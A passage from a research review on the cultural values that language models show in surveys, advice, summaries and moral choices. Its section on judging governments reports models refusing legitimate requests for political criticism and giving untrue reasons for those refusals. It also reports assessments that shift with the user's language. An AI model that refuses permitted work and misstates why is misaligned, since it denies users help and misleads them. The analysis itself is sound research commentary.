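The same researchers looked for values that models might show without being asked about them. They had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters into pairs that differed on one of the six Hofstede dimensions, such as a more individualist letter and a more collectivist one. The five models then rated the letters. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it gave a rating had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term letters, on a scale from −1 to 1, but almost no effect (0.015) on the preference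 between letters with high and low power distance. Because the instability varies by dimension, testers have to check each result separately.

A case study by Khan and colleagues shows how much a forced choice can affect the results. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between outcomes, such as saving people in one country or in another, and reported that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and also found unequal preferences. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

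This shows that "GPT-4o ranks lives by nationality" is too strong a conclusion to draw from questions that forced it to choose. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o has no such bias, because a model can learn that "no preference" is the acceptable reply to a direct question. Hofmann and colleagues' dialect tests showed that acceptable replies can hide a prejudice.

Nguyen and Ahmad found similar instability on the cultural map. Switching the instructions between neutral, friendly and combative tones moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 units. That is more than GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' study when the prompt named that country. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer to the question about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Other models were much steadier, and Qwen2.5-3B moved by no more than 0.11 units.

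They also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for every model and question. The noise is the variation in a model's answers across repeated runs and rewordings, and the signal is the variation between models. Noise exceeded signal in 49 of 117 cases. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but a weaker reason to doubt the finding that models as a group lean toward self-expression. If all the models gave nearly the same answer, the signal would be tiny even if that answer were far from Jordan's.

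### Whether a few answers predict the rest, and whether prompts can steer a model

Khan and colleagues tested two further assumptions. One is that a model which matches a culture on some issues will match it on others. They told the five models to answer Hofstede's questions as people from 65 countries, then grouped similar countries, first using all six dimensions and then only some of them. The groups based on one or two dimensions matched those based on all six hardly better than chance. The same was true of the real survey data, so the problem is partly with the dimensions. A country's individualism is a poor guide to its attitude toward uncertainty.

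The other assumption is that prompts can make a model represent a particular culture. The researchers returned to the survey of 15 countries and tried two prompts, one from earlier work and one that they optimized automatically with examples of real answers. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from a country's answers as two countries' answers were from each other. Optimizing the prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even then, the answers of a randomly chosen other country would, on average, have been a better guide to what Nigerians think than those of a model instructed to answer as a Nigerian.

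This and Tao and colleagues' finding that cultural prompting usually helps can both be true, because a model can improve and still be far from the country it is meant to match. Tao and colleagues asked whether a prompt brings a model closer to a country than it was before, while Khan and colleagues asked whether the model ends up close by human standards. The two studies also used different questions, and combining ten answers into a map position can hide errors that cancel out.

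The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the models. A country's figures are averages over many people, which tend to lie nearer the middle of a scale than one respondent's answers do. Even a real Nigerian's answers might be further from the Nigerian average than the Indonesian average is. Other studies of steering raise the separate question of whose values a model should adopt.

### Letting the model answer freely

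If forced choices distort a model's answers, researchers can ask open questions instead. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) compared four ways of asking about the same values: the original options, the options in reverse, an open question requiring a clear stance, and an open question letting the model answer freely. They told five models to answer as a person from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. GPT-4o then matched each open answer to the nearest survey option, and its choices agreed with the researchers' in 95.7% of the cases they checked.

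Reversing the order of the options again made a large difference. With the map's ten questions in English, GPT-4o gave the typical Bangladeshi answer to eight in the original order and four in the reverse order. The researchers also conclude that models match cultures better when they can answer freely, but their evidence for this is weaker. If near misses earn partial credit, one of the two open formats gave the best match in 10 of the 15 English combinations of model and country, including all five for the United States. Because there were only four formats, this would happen about half the time by chance.

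The Bengali results need particular caution. For every model, three of the four Bengali scores on the World Values Survey questions are identical to English scores for a neighboring format, which looks like a copying error. On Hofstede's questions, the models' open answers in Bengali mostly produced a different ranking of the dimensions from the real survey's. Kabir and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little Bengali to explain their answers well.

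Open answers have to be converted into scores, and here the conversion was done by another language model with its own default values. When models answered freely as Americans, 7% of their replies could not be matched to any option, typically because they said that religion or abortion was a private matter. Kabir and colleagues read these replies as an accurate reflection of individualist societies, but the replies could equally be products of safety training.

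### A preference for one end of the scale

Even a consistent answer may have little to do with what the question asks. Psychologists have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states, so they correct for this by including statements with opposite meanings. A person who worries a lot should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Someone who agrees with both probably tends to agree regardless of what the statements say.

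Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) applied this check to 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They treated each answer as a combination of a trait, such as a tendency to worry, and a response bias, a preference for one end of the scale regardless of content. A strong trait raises the score on one kind of statement and lowers it on the other, so across many respondents the two scores should move in opposite directions. A response bias moves both scores in the same direction.

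The two scores were negatively correlated among about 21,000 people who took a standard personality test (−0.69 to −0.82), but positively correlated among the models (0.61 to 0.81). Meyer and colleagues calculate that response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of differences between people. Five models each gave the same number for every statement.

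The finding also undermines the usual practice of trusting a questionnaire more when a respondent's answers to its items agree with one another. Across 29 tests, models' answers agreed most when the items all pointed in the same direction and did not agree when the test had an even mix of items pointing in opposite directions, because the apparent consistency came from the bias. Commercial models had about half as much bias as open-weight ones, but even recent models such as GPT-5.4 had more than the average person.

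Meyer and colleagues studied personality and attitudes to risk, so their percentages don't carry over directly to cultural values. Their calculation also explains differences between models and reveals little about a lean that all models share. Still, the same distortion could affect the map's questions. For abortion and homosexuality, a high number means that the behavior is justifiable, so a model that favored high numbers would look more liberal. For the question about God, 10 means "very important", so favoring high numbers would have the opposite effect. That gives some balance, but far less than a personality test with dozens of statements in each direction.

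### Whether the ranking of models holds

The best reply to these criticisms comes from Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), who argue in *GYROval* that a test of values can be useful if it ranks models consistently, even when every score rises or falls with how the tester asks. Similarly, two thermometers with different errors can both show which of several rooms is warmest.

Their benchmark has 224 short scenarios based on the two axes of the cultural map. Each scenario offers two reasonable courses of action. A model's score on one axis is the share of its answers that favor the more secular option. Its score on the other is the share that favor the more "emancipative" option, the researchers' term for the one that gives people more freedom and equality. The scenarios cover seven themes, such as family and work, and four roles for the model: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing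 on a person's behalf or judging another person's behavior. The researchers tested 20 models in English, and 11 of them also in Russian and at a second temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

On average, the models chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behavior and 57% of the time when acting as an agent. They chose it in 76% of scenarios about family and 55% of those about science. DeepSeek v3.2 hardly changed between roles on the emancipative axis, while the Russian model GigaChat 2 Max moved by 46 percentage points.

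Rankings were steadier. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models come in the same order every time. Across the four roles, W was 0.74 on the emancipative axis and 0.51 on the secular one, compared with an average of 0.25 for random rankings. Between English and Russian, W was 0.95 and 0.90 on the same axes, compared with an average of 0.50 for random rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. But the order was inconsistent in the middle of the table, and one model moved from 19th to 4th place when its role changed. So the benchmark can distinguish models at the extremes but not those in the middle.

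Option order could also explain the steady rankings, because the researchers always presented the two options in the same order. In the scenarios where they could identify the secular or emancipative option automatically, it came second 91.5% of the time. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore score high in every role, theme and language, and its rank would stay steady without reflecting any value. Meyer and colleagues describe this kind of bias. Didenko and colleagues report that an earlier pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the pilot's details are missing from their records. They plan to repeat the test with the options in both orders, as CDEval did from the start.

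GYROval has other limits. No people have answered the scenarios, so a score of 80% cannot show whether a model is more or less emancipative than Germans or Jordanians. The researchers used only one prompt format, although rewording has caused many of the problems in other studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and was also one of the models tested. Two of the Russian systems gave identical answers, so the test effectively covered 19 distinct models.

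### What a survey score can support

The evidence is good enough to say broadly that models tested in English tend to give answers closer to those of rich Western societies than of most others. Tao and colleagues found this with five models, Nguyen and Ahmad with ten, and CDEval with a different questionnaire that presented the options in both orders. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), which used prompts in the languages of 20 countries, also found the United States to be the closest match by a wide margin. Random noise would not make so many models lean the same way, and the response biases that Meyer and colleagues measured pointed in both directions.

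A claim that a model has the values of a particular country is much harder to defend, because the closest country changes with the test. It was Finland for GPT-4o on the map, Germany or the Netherlands for Claude in Pourdavood's study, and the United States in other studies. A model's answers may also lean Western without resembling those of any Western population. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, and asked each model 150,000 questions to measure the spread of its answers as well as the average. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Many models' answers also varied less than those of people within any single country.

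A score for a single model deserves little weight unless the testers used several wordings, varied the order of the options and allowed a neutral answer. They also need to report refusals. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on abortion and homosexuality in all 30 versions. These are among the questions on which countries differ most, so a score that left them out would describe the model's views on less divisive subjects.

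Even if a model answered consistently, a survey might not measure what its users care about. Most users want to know how a model will behave when someone asks it for help, and the evidence that surveys predict this is poor. Didenko and colleagues cite research in which the values that models expressed had correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.3 with their ratings of related actions, and some correlations were negative. They also cite a study of open-weight models in which questionnaire answers had almost no relation to written responses to situations. A company that wants to know what its chatbot will say about a family quarrel therefore has to test it with requests of that kind.

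## How the assumptions show in advice, summaries and moral choices

Researchers have also tested models with more ordinary requests, such as asking for advice or a summary. The results show some of the same leanings as the surveys, and a few that no survey would detect.

### Advice on personal dilemmas

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) is the closest test of what Barkin's friend experienced. It uses ten dilemmas, each told in the first person and ending with "What should I do?" In one, a newly married woman's husband wants her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and aging parents at home. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them for users from ten countries. Some prompts were in English and some in the local language, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India."

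Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and no person scored any of them. Jeripity Venkata then compared each score with a World Values Survey figure meant to show how individualist people in that country are on a related question. On average, the answers were 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, while advice for Japan was 0.43 points less individualist than the Japanese figure. By topic, the gaps were widest on women's careers and marriage. On whether to contradict a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey figures implied.

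These gaps are hard to interpret because of how the survey figures were scaled. According to the paper, the ends of the scale are the lowest and highest answers a respondent could give. Yet China's figure for attitudes to authority is exactly 1 and Mexico's is exactly 5, which would require every respondent in each country to have given the same extreme answer. The figures probably show where a country stands relative to others. Japan's figure is 5 for four of the ten dilemmas, so advice on those four could not have scored as more individualist than the survey. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes in the training data, but this ceiling could account for much of it.

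The advice scores don't depend on the survey. In English, with no country mentioned, they averaged 4.23. The table gives the averages for five of the other countries.

| User's country | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
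| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

The models clearly adapt. When a user mentioned being from India, the advice scored close to 3, which the scoring instructions define as balanced. But users who wrote in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, though not those who wrote in Hindi, got advice nearly as individualist as an English speaker's if they didn't name a country. That is roughly what happened to Barkin's friend.

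The two scoring models were given each user's country, which might have influenced their scores. The effect seems to have been small. The English prompts that named no country happened to be identical for Nigeria and the United States, and the average scores were 4.17 and 4.23.

A more serious problem is how the dilemmas are written. The student who wants to leave a degree program feels "suffocated every day", and the person whose family objects to therapy has a doctor's recommendation and says, "I genuinely need help." A sympathetic friend in many countries might take the speaker's side. A model whose answers tend to support whoever is asking would look individualist on this test. Having the parents or the husband ask for advice about the same situations would help show whether the answers reflect individualism or a tendency to support the person asking.

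### Choosing among ten answers

Open-ended advice can mention every option without choosing one, so *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) required models to choose. It used 2,182 everyday questions from CDEval, each with ten short answers written by OpenAI's o3 model. Each answer represents one of the ten cultural regions in GLOBE, a study of values in 62 societies, but doesn't name the region. Seventeen models chose an answer to each question and justified the choice.

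All 17 models chose the answer for Nordic Europe most often. They chose it 20.2% of the time on average, about twice the rate expected by chance, with a range from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The answers for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and North Africa each got less than 6%. The Nordic answer came first in all seven subject areas, with its largest share in questions about family. Rahman and Salam rotated the order of the options, so a preference for the first or last one can't explain the result. A model's choices were more closely associated with the company that made it than with that company's country.

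Rahman and Salam's description of this worldview as Western-centric is only partly right. Answers for Germanic Europe came second, but those for Sub-Saharan Africa came third, just ahead of the English-speaking countries. The regional labels also depend on o3's idea of each region. Reviewers checked that the answers were reasonable for their regions, but the study has no human choices to compare with the models'. If most people in Cairo would also pick the "Nordic" answer, the result might only show that o3 wrote its most appealing compromises under that label.

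The study is better evidence that models share a style of advice. Nearly 88% of the justifications cited two or more cultural values, and the most common pair was planning for the future and achieving goals. Only about 5% cited assertiveness, and about 6% cited gender equality. Someone who needs to confront a relative, or to object to being treated unfairly because she is a woman, may find such advice evasive. All the questions were in English, so the style might differ in other languages.

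### Summaries that change a text's values

People who ask for advice can compare it with what they know about their own families, but people who ask for a summary usually haven't read the original, so it is much harder for them to notice when the summary changes the values expressed in the original.

The clearest examples come from an old model, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from 2021 in which the model was asked to summarize laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. It presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. It turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, into an argument for controlling immigration, and a feminist critique by the French philosopher Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice based on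 supposedly natural differences between men and women.

The values in documents from the United Nations and its cultural agency, UNESCO, changed less. Johnson and colleagues suggest that wording negotiated among many countries resists this kind of change. The model may also have seen more text like this.

The study tested an older model and doesn't give an error rate. The researchers deliberately chose texts whose values differ from those of most Americans, and they judged the summaries by reading them. The model had very little post-training, so some of the failures may have occurred because it wasn't following the instruction to summarize at all. Current models are far better at that, but post-training can also introduce new leanings, so a fluent summary doesn't show that the original text's values have been preserved. A direct test would be to have a current model summarize the Australian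 policy and ask Australian readers whether they still recognize the policy's purpose.

### Moral dilemmas and a preference for inaction

Some leanings in moral advice have no obvious connection to any country. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models either to advise people facing realistic dilemmas or to predict what those people would decide. An early version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compares the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the participants in dilemmas where a person's own interest conflicted with the common good. When breaking a moral rule would produce a better result overall, the models usually favored doing nothing. People also tend to prefer inaction, which is known as omission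 bias, but Cheung and colleagues found this bias to be stronger in the models.

In a second experiment, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whatever the question. A model that advised a user against reporting a colleague's fraud, for example, might also have advised against keeping quiet if the user had asked about that instead. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both tendencies persisted in more natural questions, where human participants showed neither.

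The two tendencies call for different responses. A steady preference for inaction is an ethical bias that some users may share, since reasonable people disagree about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. Changing the decision according to whether the question mentions reporting or keeping quiet is an error, because no moral view makes the right decision depend on that wording. The comparison group in the first experiment was American, so the study can't show whether the preference for inaction fits some societies better than others.

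The Moral Machine experiment collected a much larger set of human choices, about artificial dilemmas. People around the world decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, for example a boy or an elderly man. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) turned these dilemmas into text, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models. They varied the age, sex, fitness, social status, species and number of the possible victims, and compared the models' choices with about 40 million human responses.

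Most of the models matched human preferences poorly. How well they matched varied by language, but they did about as well in languages with few speakers as in major ones. The models are now old, and the newest are from the generation of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1. The human choices show only what people prefer and, as Jin and colleagues point out, don't establish what a car ought to do.

Results from forced choices are as fragile here as in value surveys. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's judgment, and they conclude that earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold up. As precautions, Jin and colleagues presented every dilemma in both orders and checked paraphrases. Even so, completing the sentence "it should save..." is a very different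 task from responding to a worried person who asks for help.

### Judging governments and leaders

The Oversight Board's requests for protest flyers and satirical poems were part of a larger test with seven requests. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two involved violence. In each of ten places, the Board applied every request to four targets: an office such as the presidency, a named leader, an institution and the government as a whole. It sent each version five times to each of ten models and received 13,524 usable responses. Automatic classifiers sorted these into refusals and answers. On a separate sample, their labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time.

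News stories from July 2026 describe this same study under different headlines. They include an Associated Press report, ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), and Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026). "Western" in the Euronews headline is misleading, because the places where the models criticized leaders more freely included Chile, Japan and Taiwan.

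Models often gave untrue reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, in one case citing a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would have no reason to doubt the rule.

Local law can't fully explain the pattern either. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. In the Board's table on Taiwan, Gemini 3 Flash refused a quarter of the requests, but according to the text it refused none anywhere. The numbers fit the rest of the report if the Gemini and DeepSeek labels were swapped by mistake, which would mean that DeepSeek-V3 refused a quarter.

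The pattern was different for opinions, which the models declined to give 41% of the time for both groups of places. When they did answer, they were less likely to recommend supporting the government in restrictive places, but also less likely to find good reasons to protest against it. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, never recommended supporting a restrictive government, but in all five restrictive places it sometimes found no good reason to protest.

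Both answers are "no", which resolves the apparent contradiction. The tendency that Cheung and colleagues found might contribute, but it could explain the difference only if it were stronger for restrictive places. Concern for the user's safety is another likely cause. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. But the question was whether there were good reasons to join a protest, and danger doesn't make a cause less just. An answer could describe the reasons as good and the risks as serious.

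DeepSeek's answers about China are harder to attribute to caution. DeepSeek-V3 gave 60 opinions on Chinese leaders and institutions, and all 60 were favorable.

### Bias or tact when the language changes

The Board asked everything in English. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examines how Claude responds when users write in other languages. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, split about equally among 20 languages and three Claude models. Claude labeled which of 339 values appeared in each response. The researchers then looked for values that tend to occur together and arranged them along four axes, one of which runs from warmth to rigor.

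After researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, Claude's responses were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. The Hindi and Arabic responses had more polite language, humor and praise for the user's work, while the English and Russian ones more often corrected details and asked for evidence. These differences are limited as evidence because the four axes capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, and Claude may not apply a label such as "warm" in the same way in every language.

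Anthropic describes a hard case in which two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and may come away with different impressions of its quality. One could call this tact, since languages have different conventions for criticism and a blunt review that seems normal in one may seem insulting in another. Using the English manner everywhere wouldn't be neutral either, because it would impose one society's conventions on the rest.

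That defense applies to the tone of the feedback, but not to its content. If both reviews make clear that the plan will run out of money in six months, the Hindi one can be as gentle as its reader would like. If the gentleness hides the problem, the Hindi speaker may lose savings that the Russian speaker keeps. Anthropic measured the values in the responses, not how the responses affected users, so its results don't show which of these happens.

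On political questions, the content sometimes does change. ABC News describes an example from research by Waight and colleagues, who link such differences to state media in training data. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is not generally considered one. When asked in Chinese, it replied that the answer depends on how one defines democracy. Each reply is defensible alone, since the definition is disputed. But it is disputed in English too, and politeness doesn't require a different assessment of a government for readers of Chinese, so a person who speaks both languages could reasonably feel misled.

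Personal advice is less clear, because a good recommendation can depend on the user's circumstances. Language is weak evidence of those circumstances, since a Hindi speaker may live in Delhi or Toronto. Jeripity Venkata's results give reason to doubt that models use this evidence well. When the prompt already named the user's country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no clear change. The shifts were only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale, but they went in opposite directions for the same countries and dilemmas, so they can't both be well-judged adjustments to local custom.

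Evaluators can check a case by translating both answers into one language and comparing the facts, warnings and recommendations. If only the tone differs, tact is a plausible explanation. If the recommendation differs, they need to ask people who know both settings whether something in the user's situation justifies the difference. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know what kinds of variation its users who speak different languages want.

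## Whose values an answer should follow, and whether a model can be made to follow them

An evaluator needs some idea of what a good answer would be before calling a difference between two answers unjustified. People who want to remove cultural bias from models have at least four such ideas. A good answer might match what most people in the user's society think, respect universal human rights, present the range of reasonable views, or follow the values of the person asking. These standards often lead to the same advice, but not always. Suppose a father in Jaipur tells a chatbot, in Hindi, that his 26-year-old daughter wants to marry a man she met at work. The family had someone else in mind, and he asks what he should do.

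### Four standards for the father's question

One argument for following the local majority is that the family has to live with the result. If relatives and neighbors expect parents to have the final say, the father and daughter could lose support they need by following advice that ignores this. Another argument is that people in Jaipur did not give a company in California the authority to decide how families there should arrange marriages.

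But the daughter lives in Jaipur too, and so do parents who would side with her. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a standard values questionnaire, the average gap between demographic groups within a country (0.306) was nearly as large as the gap between countries (0.354). Participants' own values also differed from what they thought their community expected, so "the majority view" could mean what most people want or what most people believe others want. Yao and colleagues warn that beliefs about the community may lag behind changes in opinion. A model that repeated the supposed consensus could help preserve a rule that many families had privately abandoned.

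A human rights standard would protect the daughter regardless of what her neighbors think. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, requires the free and full consent of both spouses to a marriage. A model following this standard would have to tell the father that he may not force her to marry the family's choice. But he hasn't proposed to force her, and he may instead want to know whether to refuse his blessing, ask the couple to wait a year or meet the man's parents. The Declaration doesn't settle those questions.

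A model could list several reasonable views and leave the decision to the family, but choosing which views to list is itself a judgment, as it was for Barkin's friend. The father may also find the list useless, because he already knows his options and wants help choosing.

A model that follows the user's own values doesn't treat him as typical of his country. A liberal father in Jaipur and a conservative one in Toronto would each get advice that suits his beliefs. But the daughter has the most at stake, and she isn't part of the conversation. If her father values obedience, the model will help him press her to give in, and it will also help her resist if she consults it.

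The model also has to find out what the father values. Unless it asks him, it can only guess from his language, name or country, which brings back national stereotypes. GPT-5.4's advice on personal dilemmas depended on the country users said they were from, regardless of the language they wrote in. Jeripity Venkata calls this "sycophancy to stated identity".

### Whether less Western models conflict more with human rights

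If local values and human rights often conflict, making a model less Western could make it worse on rights. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested this with five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, an open model whose training text covers 46 languages. The models answered multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, and the researchers checked whether each model agreed more with countries that are more Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD). GPT-3.5 was the most WEIRD by this measure and BLOOM the least, with Qwen close to BLOOM.

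Three of the same models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) then judged by majority vote whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration or of three regional charters. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that the majority judged to be violations.

| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
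| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, especially on gender and equality. This roughly matches the gap between GPT-4 and both BLOOM and Qwen under the Universal Declaration. But GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, was almost level with Qwen under the Declaration and did worse than BLOOM under all three regional charters. GPT-4's lead could come from more thorough post-training rather than from Western values, and five models are too few to tell.

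Some of the verdicts are also doubtful. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, and the models judging the answers counted this as a violation of political rights, even though it describes what happens in a country without endorsing it. When two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, they disagreed on 12% of them, mostly over gender equality and discrimination. After they settled those cases with an expert's help, the judging models' verdicts matched the human ones 91% of the time.

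The study shows that on some questions, matching the majority opinion means accepting unequal treatment. In New Zealand, 91% of respondents said a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. Anyone who trains a model to match Tajik opinion has to decide whether it should do so on this question.

### Pluralistic alignment

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, start from the fact that people disagree, and ask how one model could serve them all. They describe three kinds of pluralism:

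- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
- A steerable model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture, a philosophy or a single value.
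- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a later review, writes the distributional goal as a formula:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x when it is meant to represent group g. The right side is the share of that group who give the same answer. Suppose that 60% of adults in Jaipur would tell the father to accept the match. A model that met the goal perfectly would tell about 60 of every 100 such fathers to accept it and the other 40 something else. A researcher who wants to simulate an opinion poll needs such a model, but it would be a strange source of advice, because the daughter's prospects would depend partly on chance. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that the model would repeat harmful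 opinions in proportion to their popularity.

They see different dangers in the other two. Listing every view can make weak views look equal to strong ones. Stating how much support each view has might help, though models are poor at this. Steering by a broad label can hide differences among the people it describes, so that "Indian" comes to mean one kind of Indian.

They criticize ordinary post-training for fitting a model to the average rater and treating disagreement as noise. Their experiments and other research suggest that this training can make a model's answers a poorer match for the spread of human opinion. They therefore want benchmarks that report several scores separately, test whether a model can shift between competing goals, or represent individual raters instead of averaging them.

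Developers have built systems of this kind. Modular Pluralism combines a general model with models that represent particular communities, and another model merges their answers into one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives on its own.

None of this settles which views are reasonable or which population a model should represent. Human rights could serve as a limit, since Sorensen and colleagues allow restrictions on what counts as a reasonable answer. With that limit, a sensible reply to the father might say that his daughter's consent is essential, explain how families like his disagree, and ask what matters to him and to her before recommending anything. It would mention local opinion only to tell the family what to expect from its neighbors, not to decide what the family should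 do. Putting her consent first is still a value judgment, and a developer who makes it should say so.

### Cultural prompting

Choosing a standard is only useful if developers can get a model to meet it. The easiest method is cultural prompting, which means adding an instruction such as "reply from the perspective of an Indian person". The instruction makes some of what the model has already learned more likely to appear in the answer, but it doesn't change the model itself. It therefore can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, and its effect ends with the conversation.

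Tao and colleagues found that cultural prompting usually brings a model closer to a country's values, while Khan and colleagues found that the model often remains far from them. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compares cultural prompting with writing in the local language. The researchers gave ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey in 11 languages. They used local-language prompts that specified no perspective, a general human perspective or a national perspective, and English prompts that specified a national perspective. Repeating each prompt 12 times produced 332,640 responses.

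Naming a nationality in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to that country's survey answers than switching the prompt's language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in an English prompt. Even with these prompts, the answers stayed biased toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. American, European and Chinese models gave similar answers, which were fairly neutral on most subjects and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance.

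Those models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones seem to make more use of the prompt's language. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that models' answers differ less between societies than people's answers do. In 16 societies, switching from English to a local language reduced this shortfall by 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 23% for GPT-5, 53% for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Claude Opus 4.6.

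However, more variation is not necessarily more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the most variation, but the cultural differences in its answers had a correlation of only 0.29 with the real ones, compared with 0.43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that a model can respond to a cue without faithfully representing the view that the cue stands for.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested 21 models and found that their answers leaned secular and self-expressive in every language except Hindi, in which some models switched to traditional and survival values. The father in Jaipur might therefore get very different advice in Hindi from two chatbots that would have given him similar advice in English. The same study found that people's preferences vary widely within each country, so neither chatbot's advice is certain to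 suit him.

Yao and colleagues offer some of the best evidence that cultural prompting produces stereotypes. Cultural prompting improved the fit of general models, regional models and models fine-tuned for a culture, but the simulated people were too much alike. They resembled adults under 45 more than older ones. In nearly every country studied, their answers were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants wanted for themselves. If the same is true of India, a model that answers "as an Indian person" may give the father the conventional idea of what Indians think.

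An instruction can also bring in a culture's values without naming the culture. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, had five open-weight models answer the cultural map's ten questions as people in 234 occupations. The answers varied but mostly stayed in the Western-leaning part of the map. Answers given as auditors and insurance specialists were more secular and closer to East Asian countries, while those given as counselors and therapists were near Protestant Europe. A company that tells its chatbot to act as a family counselor may be choosing a set of values without realizing it.

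### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. Unlike a prompt, it changes the numbers inside the model, so its effect lasts across conversations. A popular low-cost method called LoRA keeps the original numbers fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. If W is one of the model's original tables of numbers, the fine-tuned model uses W + sBA, where A and B are much smaller tables and s is a fixed scale. Developers can store the adapter separately and remove it later.

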